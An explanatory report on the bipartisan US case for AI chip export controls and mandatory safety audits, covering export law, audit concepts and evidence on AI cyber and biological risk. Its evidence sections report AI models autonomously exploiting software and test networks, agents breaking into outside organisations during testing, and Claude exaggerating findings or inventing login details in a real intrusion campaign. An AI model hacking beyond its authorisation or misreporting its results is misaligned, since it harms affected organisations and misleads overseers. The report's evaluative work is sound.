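# The bipartisan case for AI export controls and safety audits in the United States

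## What are frontier AI, export controls and safety audits?

Since 2025, former White House advisers, members of Congress and researchers from both parties have argued that the most advanced AI endangers US national security. They want tighter export controls on AI chips and the machines that make them. They also want mandatory safety audits, in which independent reviewers check what AI developers say about the safety of their products.

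### Frontier models and the chips they need

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers set through training rather than by hand. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems companies build on them, such as a chat product or a tool that lets a model write and run code. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general tests. A model can therefore drop out of the category as better ones appear, even if it hasn't changed. Brundage and colleagues define the frontier by capability rather than computing power or money spent because they think capability is more directly connected to risk.

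Some developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish the weights. Anyone can download, run and alter these open-weight models, and no authority can recall the copies.

A model uses computing power, or compute, at two stages, as Khawam explains in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026). During training, the developer passes vast amounts of data through the model and adjusts its weights. During inference, the finished model produces answers, and this continues for as long as it has users. Both stages consist of huge numbers of simple calculations that can run in parallel, so developers spread the work over many AI chips, which are processors designed for this kind of arithmetic. One chip would take far too long to train a frontier model. A single answer needs much less compute, but a popular product has to answer millions of people at once. A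 developer short of chips therefore has to choose between training its next model and serving customers of its current one.

According to the research group Epoch AI, the five biggest chip designers had sold about 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Around half came from Nvidia, whose chips supplied more than 66% of the AI computing power in use worldwide. Nvidia's leading chip cost $5,700 in 2016 (the P100) and $34,000 in 2022 (the H100), but the H100 does 17 times as much computation per dollar.

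### Who makes an AI chip

The chip supply chain starts with a designer. Nvidia and AMD design AI chips for sale, Google and Amazon design their own, and all four companies are American. Nvidia's H200, which comes up repeatedly in the dispute over exports, starts as a set of design files.

The files then go to a manufacturer, which for nearly all leading-edge AI chips is TSMC. It does most of this work in Taiwan. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside it and supplies data fast enough to keep it running. Three firms make this memory: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. Packaging the processor and memory together is a separate, difficult step, and TSMC controls most of the capacity for that too. According to Epoch AI, processor wafers, packaging and memory are the three main bottlenecks in AI chip production, and demand has strained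 the supply of all three since 2023.

These factories all need chipmaking equipment, the machines that lay down thin films of material, print circuit patterns on them with light and etch them. American, Japanese and Dutch companies dominate the market for this equipment. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the best-known machines, extreme ultraviolet lithography tools that print the finest patterns.

Cloud providers are at the end of the chip supply chain. They buy finished chips by the thousand, install them in data centres and rent out their use. The large American providers are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle. Renting complicates export control because a customer in one country can use a chip that stays in another.

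China has firms at several of these steps. Huawei and Cambricon design AI chips, and SMIC manufactures them. Khawam writes that these firms lag in design and cannot make as many advanced chips as China's AI developers want. The United States is strong in design, cloud services and some kinds of equipment, but it depends on Taiwan for manufacturing and on the Netherlands and Japan for many of the machines. A rule that applied only within the United States would therefore miss much of the chain. Washington has dealt with this partly through negotiation, such as the Biden administration's agreement with Japan and the Netherlands on equipment, and partly through rules that apply to goods made abroad.

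### How an export control works in law

An export control is a legal rule that forbids sending a good, software or technology abroad, or to a foreign person, without a government licence. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) distinguishes three American regimes. The Treasury Department runs financial and trade sanctions, the State Department controls weapons, and the Commerce Department controls "dual-use" items, meaning commercial products, such as AI chips, that also have military or similar uses.

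Congress gave the Commerce Department its current export control powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses them to write and enforce the Export Administration Regulations, the rules that exporters follow. Besides exports from the United States, the Act also covers "reexport", which means sending an item from one foreign country to another, and "in-country transfer", which means passing it from one holder to another within a foreign country. A buyer in Singapore who lawfully bought a chip from an American firm may still need a licence to send it to Shanghai.

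BIS keeps the Commerce Control List, which describes restricted items by type and gives each type a number. Entry 3A090, for example, covers AI chips above certain performance thresholds, including the H200. Unlisted items can also need a licence, such as when an exporter knows that an ordinary product will go into a foreign missile programme.

A licence is the government's permission for an export that the rules would otherwise forbid. BIS can attach conditions to it and can later suspend or revoke it. An applicant's chances depend heavily on the review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse by default unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Under "case-by-case review", they weigh each application on its facts. In January 2026 BIS moved applications to sell the H200 to China from the first policy to the second. Exporters still needed a licence after the change,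 but the chip's commercial prospects were very different.

The Entity List names foreign companies, research institutes and individuals subject to special licence requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security first published it in February 1997 to warn exporters about buyers who might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction. The grounds for listing have since widened to any activity contrary to American national security or foreign policy. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy decides who goes on the list. Licence applications for most listed parties face a presumption of denial, according to the bureau's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025).

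Huawei is the familiar example, and it shows a weakness of controlling companies by name. Under that November 2025 guidance, a listing did not automatically extend to a legally separate subsidiary or affiliate. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020 and reportedly moved research teams and chip-design capabilities to Honor. BIS did not list Honor, which then resumed partnerships with American firms.

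The foreign direct product rule applies American export controls to some goods made outside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* sets out two tests for several groups of products and buyers. The first is whether the item was made directly from specified American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment came from such technology. The second is whether the rule covers the destination or buyer. An item that meets both tests is subject to American regulations, and the exporter must determine separately whether the sale needs a licence.

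In 2020 BIS extended the rule to any firm that used American technology, software or equipment to produce chips for Huawei. A factory in Taiwan using American machines came under American law when it filled a Huawei order, though neither the factory nor Huawei was American. The version of the rule for advanced computing, as it stood in November 2024, also depends on who owns the buyer. It covers an AI chip made in Taiwan and bound for a data centre in Brazil if the seller knows that the data centre's ultimate parent company is headquartered in China. BIS added versions for chipmaking equipment in December 2024, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

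An export can also happen without anything leaving the country. If a company in Texas shows controlled chip-design technology to an engineer who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to China, a "deemed export". What counts, under the Code of Federal Regulations, is the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so a Chinese-born engineer who has since become a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The rule concerns technology and source code, and letting the same engineer handle a finished chip in Texas is no deemed export. It also leaves out American permanent residents and people with protected status such as refugees, as well as fundamental research of the sort that scientists ordinarily publish, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *What is a deemed export?*

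Writing a regulation is usually slow, but BIS can act faster by sending an "is-informed letter", which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for a stated item or transaction. The 2018 Act provides for such notice. In 2025 BIS informed makers of chip-design software that they would need licences to sell to China. It withdrew the requirement that July, after China had agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American firms. The Congressional Research Service's account of the episode shows how quickly such a control can be imposed and withdrawn, and how easily it can become a bargaining chip.

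### Disclosure, evaluation, audit and licensing

Export controls govern who gets the hardware. The other half of the bipartisan case concerns domestic developers, and people discussing it often use four words interchangeably even though they mean different things. An imaginary developer, Larkspur, can illustrate the differences.

Larkspur is about to release a new frontier model. The company has a safety framework, a written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. It also makes two safety claims, which are statements about what its model can do, how the company safeguards it or how it manages the model's risks. The first is that the model will refuse to help anyone make a biological weapon, and the second is that only twelve employees can copy the model's weights.

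Disclosure means that Larkspur publishes the framework, the claims and a summary of its own test results. This is useful because outsiders can quote the company's promises back to it, but they still have only Larkspur's word that the claims are true. Brundage and colleagues point out that public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test, or reveal whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. More disclosure cannot fully solve this problem, because some secrecy is legitimate. A full description of a safeguard, for example, can help an attacker defeat it.

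In an evaluation, the model might be tested by Larkspur itself, a private laboratory or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is the US government body that evaluates AI models, and it sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which, like BIS, belongs to the Commerce Department. Suppose the testers spend two weeks trying to trick the model into giving weapons advice and succeed. Larkspur's first claim was wrong, and it can repair the safeguard before release. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release testing by CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, found safety problems that developers then fixed. But questioning the model can't reveal anything about who can copy its weights.

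A safety audit is a check by an independent party, with access to non-public information, of whether a developer's safety claims are true and whether it follows its stated practices. Larkspur's auditor reads the access logs, interviews the security staff and finds that 300 accounts can copy the weights, not 12 as the company had claimed. The auditor may also test the model, so an audit can include an evaluation. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly than is usual, for any measurement of a model or the organisation behind it, and reserve "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. Their audits include both, and they sort them by depth into four levels of assurance.

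They also want auditors to hold companies to outside standards as well as to their own promises. Without outside standards, a developer that promised almost nothing would easily pass. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that already test AI systems for developers, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would presumably find more work under the regime they recommend. Their definitions are still useful, and the comparison with financial accounts, which outside auditors inspect under confidentiality, is fair.

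An auditor reports findings about Larkspur's model, and customers, insurers, the company's board or a prosecutor may act on them. Even a damning audit does not by itself keep the model off the market. Under a system of licensing before release, Larkspur may not release the model until a public authority approves it, much as a drug company in the United States needs approval before it can sell a new medicine. The authority could ask for an audit as part of the application or rely on its own tests. A law can also require audits and leave the release decision entirely to the company. Supporting mandatory audits therefore does not necessarily mean supporting licensing, although opponents of mandatory audits often warn of licensing.

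The word "licence" can also be confusing, because Larkspur might need no permission to offer its model to the American public, while Nvidia needs an export licence to ship the chips that would run a rival model in China. States can also pass their own laws on disclosure or audits unless a federal law displaces them, which lawyers call preemption.

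## What is the bipartisan case, and who makes it?

On 4 May 2026 the *New York Times* published an article by Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, and Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden. They called for tighter export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and for mandatory audits of developers' safety claims. Each idea already had supporters, but it was less common for people who had worked for rival presidents to propose both together.

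Ball was a senior policy adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in 2025. The online magazine Persuasion describes him as the primary staff drafter of the AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 strategy. He then moved to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the political right. Buchanan held several posts in the Biden White House, including special adviser on AI. By late 2025 he was at SAIS, Johns Hopkins University's international affairs school, according to ChinaTalk's interview *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*.

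### From danger to controls and audits

Ball and Buchanan open *This Is What Should Unite the Right and the Left on A.I* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) with the premise that AI already poses "immediate risks to national security". They add that the United States is competing with authoritarian powers for control of the technology's future and lacks a strong plan for the dangers. Unless that changes, they expect AI to overwhelm a government they call "distracted and sclerotic".

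Ball and Buchanan cite the speed of AI progress as evidence. When Biden took office in 2021, AI systems could barely write coherent paragraphs, and now they score above human experts on a wide variety of tests. Ball and Buchanan expect progress to continue and even accelerate, because AI systems will help researchers design stronger ones.

The two proposals address different parts of this problem. Export controls are meant to help the United States compete with authoritarian states, since a rival with fewer chips can train fewer frontier models and serve fewer users. Audits are meant to check the models that American companies build. They suit a government short of technical staff because independent reviewers can do much of the work.

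The proposals also support each other. If American developers had to undergo audits while Chinese developers caught up, opponents could say that the audits were causing the country to lose its lead. If export controls slow Chinese developers, American developers have more time for safety checks.

Ball and Buchanan propose only steps that they think both parties can accept. People can support both export controls and safety audits and still disagree about deepfakes, jobs or whether federal law should displace state AI laws. Republican bills tend to regulate how companies develop and deploy large language models, while Democratic bills tend to target individuals who misuse them, according to *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* in the libertarian magazine Reason. If that is right, an audit mandate looks more like a typical Republican bill than a Democratic one, because it falls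 on developers.

### Where the argument needs support

The case depends on the danger being near, and test scores are weak evidence that it is. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* warns that companies often test models on narrow tasks, such as multiple-choice science questions, and then claim broad abilities like reasoning. The same caution applies to Ball and Buchanan's opening, because a model that outscores experts on an exam may be no use to someone trying to shut down a power grid.

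Ball makes a different argument about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model known for finding software flaws. In a post that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, Ball says that anyone who dismisses Mythos as hype is betting against deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, and that such bets have usually lost. This is a good reason to expect more capable models but a weaker reason to expect disaster, because defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

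The argument for export controls also assumes that an American lead over China reduces the danger from AI, which is only partly true. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, an early statement of the national-security premise, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worry that rapid advances in AI could upset the balance of power and make war between great powers more likely, and that AI systems skilled at hacking or virology could spread to rogue actors. Chip controls mostly affect the balance of power. They do nothing about a criminal who misuses an American model, or one who has already downloaded an open-weight model and can run it on a modest number of chips.

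ChinaTalk's summary of its interview with Buchanan says a lead in computing power "buys the U.S. time, not safety", and that the advantage disappears unless the country also builds up its energy supply, its capacity to enforce the rules and the government's own use of AI. The case for chip controls therefore depends partly on how the time is used. A two-year lead would be worth a great deal if developers and officials used it to find and repair dangerous flaws, but much less if they used it to build the next model faster.

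Finally, audits have to reveal something that disclosure does not. In the imaginary Larkspur example, the auditor caught a false claim about access to the developer's weights. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington defence think tank, found that voluntary information-sharing between AI companies and the federal government already faced hurdles, and would probably be insufficient as transparency became more costly for the companies (CNAS, 2025). That is a reason to make audits compulsory. Even then, an auditor who depends on the developer for future business, or who sees only the documents the developer selects, could approve a false claim.

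The premise that the government is unprepared is the easiest to support, but it is also a problem for the proposals. CNAS had already written that technical expertise was concentrated in a handful of companies while the government tried to catch up. Zvi describes CAISI, the government's model-testing body, as a $15 million pilot programme and mentions a proposal to raise that to $84 million. At the 2022 price of Nvidia's H100, $15 million would buy about 440 chips. Zvi wants a much larger budget, so he has a reason to stress how small this one is, but it is small by the industry's standards. The same government would have to catch chip smugglers and decide which auditors to trust, so Ball and Buchanan's description of Washington raises the question of who would carry out their plan.

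### What the Trump administration had already adopted

In January 2025 a mandate for audits looked unlikely. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day in office. Three days later he signed another, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". That June the administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

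Chip exports were a less partisan issue. Trump scrapped Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of limits on chip exports, in May 2025, but the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) kept the aim of denying advanced chips to rivals. The White House released the plan on 23 July under the names of the science adviser Michael Kratsios, the AI and crypto adviser David Sacks and Marco Rubio, then acting as national security adviser. Its stated goal was global dominance in AI, and its section on security included export controls, model evaluation and biosecurity.

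On chips, the plan focused on enforcement. It recommended that agencies work with industry on features that verify a chip's location, according to BusinessGhana's *Trump's AI Action Plan aims to block chip exports to China*. A location reading from Shenzhen, for example, would reveal a false customs declaration. The plan also called for the Commerce Department to work with intelligence agencies to find where buyers divert chips, and to make more checks on users in countries where diversion is common, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Export Controls and America's AI Action Plan* (2025).

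The plan went further on equipment, calling for Commerce to develop controls on subsystems inside chipmaking machines. The United States and its allies already restricted the main machines but left many of the subsystems uncontrolled. Under the plan, the government would also develop a strategy to "induce" allies to adopt matching controls, as WorldECR's *AI 'Action Plan' paves way for new controls on semiconductor subcomponents* (2025) reported.

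The plan was much more cautious about AI developers. It said that the government should be at the forefront of evaluating national security risks in frontier models, but this meant testing models rather than checking companies' claims about themselves. The law firm Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* said such evaluations were unlikely to bring new regulatory requirements at first, and noted that CAISI has no power to issue regulations. The plan suggested that regulators might eventually use evaluations when applying existing law, which is much weaker than requiring developers to admit an auditor.

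About nine months before the article, the administration had accepted most of the case for export controls and almost none of the case for audits. The plan's goals were also nonbinding, according to the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's *White House releases 'America's AI Action Plan'* (2025). By June 2026 the administration had still not achieved its aims on chips, equipment and allies, David Feith wrote in *AI American Dream*, his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee. Feith favours strict controls, but he is also a former Trump official and was criticising his own side.

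### How Ball and Buchanan reached it

Buchanan's position on chips had changed little in years. He told ChinaTalk that he became convinced between 2018 and 2020, as researchers worked out scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably as developers add computing power and data. If computing power determines how good a model is, a government that controls the supply of chips has some control over AI. Buchanan brought this view to the White House in 2021 but, by his own account, could not yet prove it. He joined a small team that pushed early for export controls, and he now thinks events have proved the team right about the importance of computing power. He is judging his own policy, however. The growth of AI since 2021 does support his view that computing power matters, but it does not show whether the controls worked.

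Ball's position changed more. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions and hire outside auditors every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 Ball supported SB 53, a narrower California law that relies mainly on disclosure, requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. By May 2026 he was asking for mandatory audits. The shift is smaller than it looks, because SB 1047 contained much besides audits and he could have opposed it without objecting to them. He already supported export controls, and in November 2025 he told a House subcommittee about gaps in the rules on chipmaking tools (Ball 2025, *Export Control Loopholes*).

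Ball still opposed letting officials decide which models companies may release. When the White House informally pressed Anthropic over access to Mythos, he called the result an "informal, highly improvised" form of licensing, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day government review. Hashim's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Ball thought the order a mistake, though he considered it a win for the people in the administration who worry most about safety. His support for compulsory audits is consistent with rejecting a voluntary review, because an audit ends in a report that many people can act on, while a review before release gives officials a chance to delay a product, and a company that depends on government goodwill may not feel free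 to refuse.

The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* (2026), a podcast from later that month, covers his argument against leaving decisions about frontier AI to a small circle of officials. Its description also mentions his concerns about export controls, but he probably hasn't reversed his position. Eight days earlier, the Commerce Department had used an export control to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, as Page (2026) recounts in *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*. Ball could object to that restriction and still want to keep Nvidia's best chips out of China.

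### Supporters and critics

Support for chip controls extends well beyond two former advisers. In *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, calls for stronger rules on chips, cloud computing and chipmaking equipment. It also calls for the means to track and potentially disable foreign projects that develop dangerous capabilities, which is much more aggressive than refusing a licence.

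In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block exports of advanced AI chips to adversary nations. According to Lawfare, the committee's Republican chairman led the effort and the White House's AI adviser, Sacks, criticised it. Sacks had signed the Action Plan six months earlier. The main dispute over chips was therefore among Republicans, and between Congress and the president over who decides on exports.

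Agreement on rules for developers is at a much earlier stage than a 42 to 2 vote on a bill. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in Congress published a joint discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. They argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that a law would last only if both parties wrote it.

Some early reactions to the article came from people who knew Ball's earlier work. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission who generally opposes new AI regulation, was surprised by Ball's position. Ramez Naam, a technology writer and investor, thought audits mattered less than securing the wider world. An audit of an American company does nothing to stop an attacker with a stolen or foreign model, whereas a hospital that has repaired its software is safer whoever attacks it.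 But a government could both audit companies and strengthen these defenses. The Action Plan already included investment in biosecurity, and the America First Policy Institute also wants to make the country more resilient to AI-enabled threats.

Others doubt that Washington can run export controls steadily enough for them to work. After scrapping the Diffusion Rule, Trump relaxed the controls on chips such as the H200 and put a 25% tariff on those chips, while Congress pushed to tighten the rules. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that this combination prevents supply-chain partners from planning. A Dutch toolmaker has little reason to give up Chinese customers at Washington's request if Washington may reverse the policy within a year.

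### Their ties to AI companies

Ball announced on 18 June 2026, a little over six weeks after the article, that he was joining OpenAI. He gave 6 July as his starting date in the Foundation for American Innovation's *That Untravell'd World* (2026). He was to lead a new team called Strategic Futures, reporting to the company's chief strategy officer, and remain a nonresident senior fellow at the think tank. The job covers OpenAI's policy on frontier AI and its internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). Ball told Axios that he chose OpenAI because many of the key breakthroughs of recent years had come from there.

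A copy of *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter, lists Buchanan as a consultant to Anthropic. It does not show whether he already had that role in May.

Both companies have a stake in the article's proposals. Export controls hamper their Chinese competitors. Audits would take time and expose the companies' mistakes, but a company of OpenAI's size can handle an audit more easily than a small rival can, and a clean report might help it win government customers.

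## How strong is the evidence that frontier AI endangers national security?

When Ball and Buchanan wrote that AI already threatens national security, much of the evidence came from the companies that sell the models. Government testers and security firms have since added a lot more evidence.

The evidence is strongest for cyberattack. Frontier models can now break into fairly well-secured test networks without human help, and criminals and spies have started using AI in real intrusions. The evidence is weakest for biology and chemistry, where the largest public laboratory trial found little effect, though it used models that are now out of date. AI agents, models that take actions on a computer, have also broken into outside organisations while developers were testing them. Those break-ins are well established, but they provide little evidence of how much damage such agents could do.

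### Finding flaws in software

In early 2026 Anthropic's best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding software flaws that an attacker could use (vulnerabilities) but could almost never turn them into working attacks (exploits). That April the company announced that Claude Mythos Preview could do both.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested the model. They gave ​it a program and its source code on a machine with no internet connection, and asked it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, ran the program to check suspected flaws and wrote a report. Another copy of the model then judged whether the flaw was real and important.

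Carlini and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed these flaws, but the researchers report that Mythos Preview also found previously unknown ones in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would have let an attacker crash machines remotely. The thousand runs that found it cost less than $20,000 in total. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for exploits overnight and had a complete, working one the next morning, which suggests that serious hacking may soon need much less skill.

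The researchers ran Mythos Preview once from each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source software, and it took complete control of ten fully patched programs. It also found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' programs apart, but could not turn the flaw into a working exploit.

Outsiders could check very little of this at the time. Software maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, so Anthropic withheld the details of the rest. It published digital fingerprints of some of its findings. These will later prove that it had the findings in April, but not that the flaws were serious. Anthropic also hired security contractors to review 198 of the model's reports, and they agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. Based on this, the company suggested that its remaining findings might include over a thousand more critical flaws. That estimate assumes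 the other reports resemble those 198, but Anthropic's practice was to send the most severe reports for human review first.

The post lists a Ben Buchanan as a contributor but doesn't identify him further. If he is the article's co-author, he worked on some of the evidence for his own premise.

### Attacking a test network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that doesn't sell AI models, so its results are better evidence than a developer's own. It tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practice attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network. An attacker must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

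Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Opus 4.6 averaged 16. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, as AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

The rise from three to six could easily be luck, since each version had only ten attempts. The newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is stronger evidence of improvement because no model had finished it before.

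A defended network is a harder target than either of these. A bank's security staff watch for strange logins, and software shuts down programs that behave suspiciously, so a clumsy intruder may lose access within minutes. The Last Ones had no defenders, and a model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. The model also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to their network.

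AISI has also tried to measure how quickly models are improving by estimating the longest tasks, in expert working time, that they can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The exact rate is uncertain because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more and the newest models solve nearly all of them, but AISI found rapid growth under every method of calculation it used.

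On 1 September 2026 OpenAI rated a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its safety framework. It was the first OpenAI model to reach that level (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The April 2025 version of the framework reserved the level for models that could, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. The rating was, however, OpenAI's judgement of its own product. OpenAI restricted the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests.

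AISI published a partial check three months later. It had built a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had helped to review the design. The range imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on its machines. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted route for the attacker to find, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The models had to take administrative control of the research section without any advice from AISI on how to do it.

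GPT-6 Astra solved a cybersecurity simulation in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

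Even so, Zero Energy was easier than it sounds. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. An important Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems that should have been harder to reach, although the models still had no passwords. The network was small and didn't use the cloud services that most organisations rely on.

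The NCSC's Peter Haigh warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-secured organisation or get past a capable security team. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, given the poor security the NCSC often sees. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks.

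### Attacks outside the laboratory

Real attackers appear to have been slower to reach this level, though some may have gone undetected. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to target about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. By Anthropic's account, AI did 80 to 90% of the work and people stepped in at a handful of decision points. The company also admitted that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented login details. Outsiders could not check the percentage because only Anthropic had the full record of how the hackers used its model.

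*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the defence contractor Booz Allen, treats the campaign as the moment when AI went from assisting hackers to doing the hacking. Booz Allen wants the United States to speed up work on AI for both cyberattack and defence, and could expect to win some of that work. The campaign is also awkward for supporters of chip controls, because the hackers used an American model over the internet.

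A year later Google reported an attack system that was closer to fully automated. Its researchers found an exposed server running a system called exploit_agent, with notes in Russian. The system studied security updates to popular web software, identified the flaw each one fixed, and wrote and launched attacks on it. Its operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026).

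*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) states the finding more broadly than Google did. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws with no human involved. A person still built the system and chose its targets. Google also said current attack tools of this kind sacrifice stealth for speed and leave traces that make them easier to catch.

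These systems are spreading, though. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using one of them, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare and energy. Google also found signs that a group linked to China was building its own system, probably for espionage. Google counted 22 zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about) in August 2026, compared with a monthly average of 8 in 2025. The increase is consistent with AI helping attackers, but the count does not separate attacks that used AI from those that did not.

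The website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 reported attacks since January 2023 in which attackers used AI or credibly seem to have done so. There were 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. AI assisted a person in 197 of the 289 attacks and ran on its own in 25. The site rates the evidence of AI use as confirmed in only about half the cases, and it warns that it counts published reports. Some of the increase may therefore come from investigators looking harder for AI.

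In the year to August 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks and classed 80 as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, such as a phishing email or the misuse of a real account. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, blamed years of neglected basic security rather than AI itself. But the agency also expects AI-powered attacks on critical British infrastructure within two years, according to its *Cyber chief* (2026).

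A recent attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, may be the most serious case, but it adds little to the evidence until investigators publish more. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that some of the department's services were still offline a week later and that Prime Minister Andy Burnham called the attack "AI-enabled". That phrase could describe anything from a well-written phishing email to an AI that ran the whole operation.

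### Biology and chemistry

The main fear in biology is that a chatbot could help someone with little training make a dangerous virus. Frontier models outscore experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, but a person who knows what to do may still contaminate samples or order the wrong materials.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work in biology. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but no chatbots. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that imitate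 the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) finished all three core tasks, the main measure, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. Three more successes in one group would have made the result look quite different. The data are consistent with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to more than two and a half times as likely.

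There were signs of a smaller benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% kept human cells alive and growing, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. AI users also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. On the DNA assembly task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

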